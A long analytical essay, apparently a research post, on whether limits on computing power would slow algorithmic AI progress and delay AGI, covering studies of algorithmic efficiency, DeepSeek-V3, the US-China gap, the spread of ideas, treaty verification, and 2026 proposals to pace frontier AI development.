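Barnett concluded that caps alone were "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress" and that export controls were also unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

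The published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the larger tests that other researchers did later, so the research used more compute than Barnett counted. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. His count also treats a small improvement the same as the transformer, so losing half of the improvements could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

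Research on algorithms is also using more computing power. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5× a year. If the trends continue, a typical improvement of this kind in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That many FLOP is the most MIRI's proposal would allow for training a new model, and that much hardware is more than 60 times what it would let people keep unregistered. Such a cap would have done little to stop the invention of the transformer, but by 2028 it could be a serious obstacle to this kind of research.

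### Improvements that work best at large scale

A method that is cheap to discover may still need a lot of compute to be useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the relationship between a model's ability and its training compute as a straight line:

*Ability = k × log(training compute) + b*

A method that raises b saves every developer the same proportion of compute. One that raises k makes the line steeper, so it helps large models more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that is equivalent to doubling compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP but to multiplying it by a thousand at 10²⁵ FLOP.

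Some of the most important methods seem to need large scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) describes tests on a small version of GPT-2. Three methods that help models of any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Based on published research, Josephson estimates gains of 10× to 50× or more from methods that need large scale, mainly the transformer and its descendants. The comparison is rough because only the smaller figure comes from his team's own experiments. He expects chip restrictions to slow progress, since researchers without enough compute may never notice how good such a method is.

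*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this more directly by training small transformers and comparing them with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced. The transformers needed 7.9× less compute to reach an easy target and 29× less to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, the paper estimated that better methods had reduced the compute needed by 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. The transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be only about 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

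Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress", almost the opposite of Barnett's conclusion. Both could be partly right, because researchers with eight chips can invent a method like the transformer but can't easily find out how well it works in a model a million times larger.

The 2023 figure extends the trend to runs more than 10,000 times larger than the experiments, so it could be badly wrong. Even if the figure is right, it offers little protection to a threshold as high as MIRI's, because the 3,360× saving applies to runs of about 10²² FLOP and a developer could legally use a hundred times that much. Future methods might need more than 10²⁴ FLOP to show their value, and the limit would hold those back.

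Better training data may be at least as important as better algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) made an early case for this, though it also noted signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by combining typical model designs from 2019 to 2025 with typical public datasets from those years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by 12×, and better designs by only 3.7×. Using the newest of both improved efficiency by just 1.57× a year.

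Developers can test ways of filtering data on small models, so a shortage of chips might not slow progress in data filtering much. But Patel and Han think carefully chosen data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. They also tested only pre-training, and a lot of recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

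If AI systems take over much of AI research, they might find new methods far faster than people do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as developers have enough compute to use them. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms would not help until developers had more chips. Nobody has shown that the real limit is this strict. Epoch AI's review also considers the opposite possibility, that automated researchers would find methods that work well without more compute, but Ho thinks this would probably be hard.

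*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that even when methods favor large models, smaller developers catch up with the leading companies in the long run, provided those developers get some share of the field's progress.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of efficient methods making up for a shortage of chips. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, the chips with slower connections that Nvidia sold to China. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about eleven times as many. DeepSeek saved compute by using only part of the model for each word, doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision, and making it more efficient for the model to look back over earlier text.

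The comparison covers only the final runs, so it leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts and the cost of buying the chips. It also excludes the compute behind any other models that developers used to produce training data, and it treats an hour on an H800 as equal to an hour on an H100.

Using Llama 3.1 405B for comparison also makes the saving look larger. It was five months older, and the critic of Scher's method said Meta was widely thought to have built it with a lot of compute and inefficient methods. Five months of progress at 10× a year would explain a saving of 2.6×, and even 60× a year would explain only 5.5×. The rest of the elevenfold difference must come from something else, such as DeepSeek's skill, Meta's inefficiency or data from other models.

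DeepSeek still needed a lot of hardware. Its final training run was equivalent to 2,000 chips working for 58 days. At the same speed per chip, 16 chips would have taken about 20 years. The chips were H800s, which the first US export rules permitted, so the model is weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have done under stricter controls.

Barnett's list gives some support to Jensen Huang's claim that scarcity made Chinese researchers develop smarter algorithms. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 improvements he found in DeepSeek-V3. But Barnett warns that companies tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek might have made the same discoveries with more chips.

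### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese developers have remained months behind American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, their best models trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

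Later evidence is mixed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it did much worse than the newest leading models on early tests of hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A smaller figure of four months, also from Epoch AI, compares models anyone can download with closed ones, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries.

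A small gap in performance between US and Chinese models is consistent with a lag of seven or eight months, because a few percentage points on a test can take months of work to gain. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%.

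Comparing two models gives a rough idea of how far better methods have made up for a shortage of chips. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025 after about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 three months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times as much. If Moonshot's methods had been only as good as OpenAI's, this gap in compute should have put it about a year behind, since effective compute grows about 15× a year. Chinese models have instead trailed by seven or eight months.

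The comparison suggests that better algorithms, better data and copying have made up for part of China's shortage of compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and a single model from each country isn't representative. Some of this progress comes from ideas and models that American companies have published or failed to protect.

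## Can algorithmic ideas be kept from spreading?

People who take hardware growth as given think that researchers can at least keep their ideas to themselves. MIRI did so in 2018, but few people were trying to copy its work. A valuable idea can get out in at least six ways:

| Route | Recent case |
|---|---|
| Papers | In April 2026, Google researchers published a way to train one model across loosely connected groups of chips |
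| Open-weight models and their reports | In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download and explained how it had trained it |
| Staff changing jobs | In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI |
| Theft | In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about its AI computing systems |
| Learning from a model's outputs | In January 2025, academics trained a model called s1 on 1,000 questions with worked answers from Google's Gemini |
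| Independent rediscovery | In January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot described similar ways of training reasoning models on the same day |

Ding's files were mostly about chips and data center software. Proven thefts of training methods are rare, perhaps because such thefts are hard to notice. A method may fit into a few sentences. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes algorithmic secrets as "often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure".

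### What leading companies still publish

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. This changed after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024 that the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret and sometimes to stop publishing.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its rules, introducing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers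 for general use now". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems.

Counts of papers show a smaller change. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, found that the share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, and that the share has since declined by 14%. If that decline is proportional, industry still funds nearly a tenth of the papers.

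Startups publish much less. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, and his colleagues found that more than half of 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion each had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper (Xu, 2026, *More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper*). OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

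The study didn't count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies now use to announce their work. These counts also can't show how important the missing papers would have been, since a company could publish hundreds of minor results while withholding a major one.

AI companies have a good commercial reason to withhold results. Xu quotes the AI researcher Nur Ahmed, who points out that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but other companies built their businesses on it without paying Google.

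The ideas companies withhold for profit aren't necessarily the ones a government would want to suppress. Barnett notes that leading AI companies still publish research on distributed training. A company with enormous data centers may lose little by publishing a distributed training method, even though the method could undermine controls on chips.

### Employees who change jobs

Secrecy may also drive away the people who know the secrets. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

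Zeki's founder said DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its stricter publication rules. Employees also blamed low morale and better offers elsewhere, so it is unknown how much the rules contributed. But 60% of those who left went to three direct competitors.

Employees can't legally take confidential files to a new job, but they still bring their experience. Someone who remembers which methods failed can save a new employer months of experiments without copying anything. California, where many AI companies are based, also does not enforce most agreements that would stop people from joining a competitor.

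### How other companies reproduced o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and that its answers improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

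| Date | Event | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek lets the public try an early reasoning model | 69 |
| November 28, 2024 | Alibaba releases a small reasoning model for anyone to download | 77 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and a report on its training | 130 |
| January 31, 2025 | Academics publish s1, with its data and code | 141 |

DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American high school students, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. OpenAI's lead over a downloadable model had therefore lasted a little over four months, at least on problems of this kind.

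DeepSeek's method was fairly simple. It gave its model questions with answers that a program could check, had the model answer each question several times, and compared the answers with each other:

*Score of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation*

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning like that in the correct answers.

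DeepSeek published this way of scoring answers in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI's announcement may therefore have helped competitors mainly by showing that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth trying.

The replication may not have been fully independent. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying those models' reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages it used to train the underlying model included some AI-generated text.

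Copying o1 took little computing power for a company that already had a strong model. DeepSeek reported that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, 5% of what V3's final training run had used, though 16 chips would still have needed more than a year to do it. The academics who made s1 avoided most of that computation by starting with a model that Alibaba had released and training it on Gemini's worked answers. Their training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the number that MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep unregistered.

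OpenAI had probably kept the idea to itself for much longer before the release. Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023, and later reported that the company's work on reasoning had grown out of it. If so, the method remained exclusive for at least 14 months, including about ten before anyone outside the company could use the model. Keeping a product private as well as its method seems to protect an idea better, but the company then can't sell the product.

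Earlier models took longer to reproduce, and secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main reason. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, yet Meta took two years to offer researchers a model of the same size. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model, and Meta released a roughly comparable one 16 months later. Three hand-picked cases prove little, but the longest delay followed the model that OpenAI had explained most fully. Few organizations in 2020 had the money and chips to copy GPT-3.

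Some algorithmic ideas do stay secret for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician working for British intelligence, discovered RSA encryption in 1973, and his employers kept his work secret until 1997. But three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently discovered and published it in 1977, four years after Cocks, in a field with far fewer researchers than AI has now.

### Banning research by treaty

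A government could try to slow AI by forbidding research, as MIRI's draft agreement would. The best argument that a ban could work is that few people can advance the most capable systems. Scher gives a range from thousands, if officials count only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if they include every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, which fits Zeki's count of 20,900 people at ten companies. Barnett adds that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret program without anyone noticing.

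A ban could stop much of the progress even if inspectors missed some violators, because it would also discourage people who weren't afraid of getting caught. Investors would leave the field, and many scientists would stop working on it to obey the law or protect their reputations. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

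Proving this to a rival country would be much harder. Scher lists 28 measures that could help, from search warrants to AI programs that review a company's code. None of them works like counting chips, because an inspector who finds no forbidden research can't tell whether none took place or somebody hid it.

Eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the improvements that Barnett studied, and a government could put them in an ordinary office with a small team. Scher considers clusters of this size "effectively undetectable", so other countries would have to rely on spies, interviews and informers. He suggests large rewards for informers, like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for informers and their families might also help.

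Inspections have a less encouraging record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power. Lie detectors might suggest whom to investigate further, but scientists haven't shown them to be reliable for screening.

Known AI companies would be easier to monitor. Inspectors could work there full-time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and an AI program could screen the company's code and report only suspected violations. The inspectors would still have to ensure that the program received all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Better training data would be particularly hard to police, since a carefully chosen set of documents may look much like any other.

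The secret team would eventually need far more than eight chips to use its ideas. Inspectors would review the training code on registered clusters, so the team would need a secret data center. Scher thinks secret data centers would be the hardest problem for inspectors.

### When AI systems do the research

The small number of qualified people is less of an advantage if AI systems can do their work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on one part of that work, choosing experiments and learning from the results. For each of eight AI research tasks, the model described the experiments it wanted, and a separate AI system, the same in every test, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100.

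Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions. The best human attempt at each task set the standard:

*Compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score ÷ compute the model needed to reach it*

If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the multiplier would be 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

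The models' final results improved more slowly. Relative to the expert's final score, and ignoring the compute each attempt used, they have doubled every 14.6 months, and the pace hasn't increased. The tasks also had fast, clear scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed this scoring from four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to measure the drop reliably. The researchers didn't test whether models can choose worthwhile problems.

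None of the 540 classified solutions contained a component missing from the published literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive under the same limits. Most of the better solutions combined already published methods. If AI systems can do this cheaply, withholding a combination of known methods will give little protection, because anyone with a similar model and enough chips can look for it. A fundamentally new method might stay secret for longer.

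Developers could slow this kind of rediscovery by keeping their best research models to themselves. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), half of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected companies to release them. If companies did keep them internal, fewer people might know each new idea, which would reduce leaks through staff. But a thief who stole such a model could run as many copies as the available chips allowed and have them do research around the clock.

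If AI systems took over AI research, ideas would probably become harder to withhold, and research would depend more on chips. Scher writes that most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but that once AI systems are good enough at it, "only compute is needed". The systems would need chips to think as well as to run experiments. In one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, making Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments raised its multiplier by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the gain in the multiplier could have been due to chance.

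Each chip would also accomplish more. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year, and experiments that once took a month on one chip would take about two days. That is a long extrapolation from small tasks, and the largest companies run many experiments at once on thousands of chips. Still, a government trying to stop automated research would probably have to find smaller and smaller clusters, and it could no longer learn much about who was doing the work by interviewing scientists.

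## How much would limits on computing power delay AGI?

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a limit on compute would delay AGI:

*Years to AGI = G ÷ (log₁₀ h + log₁₀ a)*

G is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute that developers still need to reach AGI. Each year, the compute used to train the largest models grows by a factor of h, and algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by a factor of a. The table below assumes that AGI needs 100,000 times today's effective compute, so G is 5. Its first row uses growth rates close to recent ones. The other rows show what happens if a strict limit cuts h to 1.3, if slower algorithmic progress cuts a to 1.5, or if both happen.

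| What slows down | h | a | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Algorithms | 4 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| Hardware | 1.3 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Both | 1.3 | 1.5 | 17 |

A limit on hardware delays AGI by about four years if algorithmic research continues as before, and by more than twelve if research slows too. Slower research adds almost nine years once hardware growth has slowed, because algorithms then supply about 80% of the remaining growth. It adds less than two years while hardware is growing fast.

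It probably would slow, because researchers test their ideas on chips, although Barnett and Gundlach and colleagues disagree about how many they need. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*Software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

A company with the same researchers but a tenth of the compute would make progress at about 35% of its former speed, which would reduce *a* from 3 to about 1.5. If *h* fell from 4 to 1.3, it would take about two years for researchers to have a tenth of the compute they would otherwise have had. So 1.5 is a reasonable guess for *a*, but it would fall to that level gradually and might keep falling.

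### What the formula leaves out

The delay is proportional to G, which nobody knows. If developers need only one more tenfold increase, AGI is 11 months away at current rates. Slowing hardware would make that 20 months, and slowing both would make it almost three and a half years.

The formula also assumes that the limit starts today. If governments wait two years to slow both inputs, developers will already have covered 2.2 of the five tenfold increases, and AGI will arrive about 12 years from now instead of 17. If governments wait four years, the same limit will delay AGI by less than two years.

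Hardware growth may also slow without any policy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will become more cautious as investments reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It also estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing the product. If h would fall to 2 anyway, AGI would take 6.4 years without a limit, and a limit that reduced h to 1.3 would add only two years.

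Finally, the formula assumes that a stays constant, although AI systems are already speeding up AI research. If they raised a to 10 and a hardware limit didn't affect this, cutting h to 1.3 would delay AGI by only about 16 months. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so the limit would also affect how many of them a company could use.

### A forecast of slower compute growth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect this trend.

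They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, so researchers need more and more experimental compute to keep progress steady. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates over the period, so under these assumptions their growth rates must be proportional:

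*Future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)*

If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, horizon growth halves too, which is a very tight link between hardware and algorithms. If algorithmic progress (a) followed hardware growth (h) this closely in the example with G at 5, cutting h to 1.3 would reduce a to about 1.2, and AGI would take more than 24 years.

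Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. They project that this slowdown would delay AI systems that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

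To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them come mostly from compute. Ten times as much compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and this relationship held fairly well across four orders of magnitude. From the same data, they estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×.

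The largest models gained somewhat less from extra compute than the trend predicted. Allowing for this increased the delay to week-long tasks from two years to seven, because developers needed more compute to reach that milestone. Including the number of human researchers made little difference, as halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The projection depends heavily on the assumption that compute is the main limit on research. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing many more chips. If that happened, slower compute growth would cause much less delay. Two model families are also little evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s, and the projection covers only one company, whose spending plans could change.

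### When AI speeds up the research

More recent forecasts give AI a large role in research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the group's forecasters now think that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In August, the member with the shortest timelines had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

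Tadepalli thinks METR's figure attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and the extra compute then causes some of the acceleration. After accounting for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and concludes that limits on research compute would be more effective than METR's estimate suggests.

Small changes in these models can move the forecast more than most policies would. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forum post, adapts the AI Futures Project's model and assumes compute grows about 2.8× a year whatever else happens. It also assumes AI will be slow to learn which experimental results matter in the real world, since researchers can't easily score this. The model then predicts that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. If AI learns this skill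 as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves 20 months earlier, to June 2027.

### One company's pause and a worldwide limit

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

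The AI Futures Project expects the six-week delay to have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model gives a median effect of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, although the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its researchers can keep running experiments with help from its existing models, and the large run can use whatever they learn before it starts in January. The delay gives Anthropic the time it wanted for security and alignment work, but it is a poor way to postpone dangerous capabilities.

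Even a complete stop at one company would have a limited effect. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor and stops for a year. If the competitor continues as before, the first AGI arrives at most three months later. If the leading company rents its chips, stopping might also free some of them for competitors. A worldwide limit on compute would slow all companies at once, and no competitor could take over the unused chips.

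In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slowing American AI would also slow Chinese AI, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The effect would be smaller if Chinese companies were good at finding their own methods.

A national limit falls between a company's pause and a worldwide one. Lifland thinks that reducing the danger enough will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is more optimistic about acting alone. He argues that the American lead matters less than the country's AI compute, which is about nine times China's and could be used to speed up again if necessary. He considers several ways this could go wrong, including export controls failing and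 China pooling its compute.

### The overhang objection

One objection to limiting compute is that it creates an overhang, which would let developers catch up quickly once the limit ended. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if developers can recover most of the progress they missed and either the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it.

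How much of the delay developers can make up later depends on what governments limit. If governments cap training runs but not chip production, companies can keep buying chips to serve customers. If the total stock of computing power grew 2.5× a year, it would be about 98 times as large after five years, and developers could use much more of it for training as soon as the cap ended.

If governments freeze annual chip production instead, the stock grows much less. When a stock has been growing 2.5× a year, the latest year's production makes up 60% of it. Five more years of production at that level would add three times the original stock, quadrupling it, or somewhat less if some chips wore out. Even then, growth wouldn't slow to 1.3× until the third year, after 1.6× in the first and 1.4× in the second.

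To compare the two kinds of limit using the formula, suppose each lasts five years and G is 5. When the limit ends, developers can increase training compute by as much as the stock has grown, and hardware and algorithms return to their original growth rates. Without any limit, AGI would arrive in 4.6 years.

| Limit for five years | AGI if algorithms still improve 3× a year | AGI if they improve 1.5× a year |
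|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs stay at today's size | 5.6 years | 7.0 years |
| Chip production stays at today's level | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |

Under a cap on training runs, researchers could use the growing stock of chips for experiments, so algorithms might continue to improve 3× a year. Five years of restrictions would then delay AGI by only about one year. A production freeze would also limit experiments, and if algorithmic progress slowed to 1.5× a year, the delay would be about three and a half years. The delay might be longer because chipmakers would need time to expand their factories after the freeze.

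Developers may not be able to use all the extra chips at once. A huge training run takes months, and methods that work on small models can fail on much larger ones. Some of the chips would be old or in use serving customers. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models on them. But a shortage of compute could lead researchers to look for more efficient methods, and some of these might work even better once compute became plentiful.

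Governments could avoid a sudden jump by lifting the limit gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes caps that rise over time at a rate the government can adjust. It warns that pausing and restarting too early could leave the same amount of time, or even less, for the period when extra time would be most useful. It also recommends capping each company's total research compute, taxing research compute below the cap, and separately limiting single training runs to guard against evasion.

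MIRI's draft agreement would restrict training and research and could also cap chip production, which would answer much of the objection while countries comply. But a country that broke the agreement would still have all its existing chips. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simpler deal between the United States and China to limit the gigawatts of data centers they add. That would slow the growth of the compute stock, but companies could still replace their old chips, as they could under a data center moratorium.

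Even with an overhang, a temporary limit delays AGI in all four cases in the table. But progress is faster once the limit ends, which gives people less time to study each generation of models before the next. A temporary limit may therefore be more acceptable to someone who wants to delay AGI than to someone who mainly wants it to arrive gradually.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Reece (2026) quotes the letter's argument that society may need "the option to buy time". The letter didn't propose a particular limit on chips or training. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

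In November, Amodei (2026) set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The plan would also let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also supports the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, three bills on chip controls.

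The plan's speed limit would bar a company from using a much stronger model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their successors in a rapid chain without human understanding. The rule would not limit the number of chips or the size of training runs, so a company could spend the wait running experiments with its older models.

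The AI Futures Project has suggested stronger limits. One would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. Another would make them use most of their compute to serve customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) developed the second idea into a proposal that each company use at most 15% of its compute for research on making AI more capable. Companies would publish how they used their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures.

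| Proposal | What it would limit | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| July open letter | No specific limit | No estimate |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if used throughout the period of rapid progress | Using its new frontier models to improve later ones | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait | The same, for all frontier companies | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
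| Larsen and Dean's 15% cap | Compute for research on making AI more capable | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Research, as part of an international plan | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 |

The estimates for both waiting periods come from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland calls the assumptions for the longer wait generous, since it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model. The ranges around the medians are also wide. The date for Plan A is a goal. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group would pursue it by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

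Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. The AI Futures Project's estimates of the delay are even lower, probably because a company can keep doing research with older models during each wait.

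A cap on research compute would have a larger effect because it would slow experiments. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for research on making AI more capable. Reducing this to 15% would leave its researchers with less than a quarter of their former compute. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would slow to about half its former speed if the amount of research labor stayed the same. The slowdown might be greater, because AIs that do research also need some of that compute to run.

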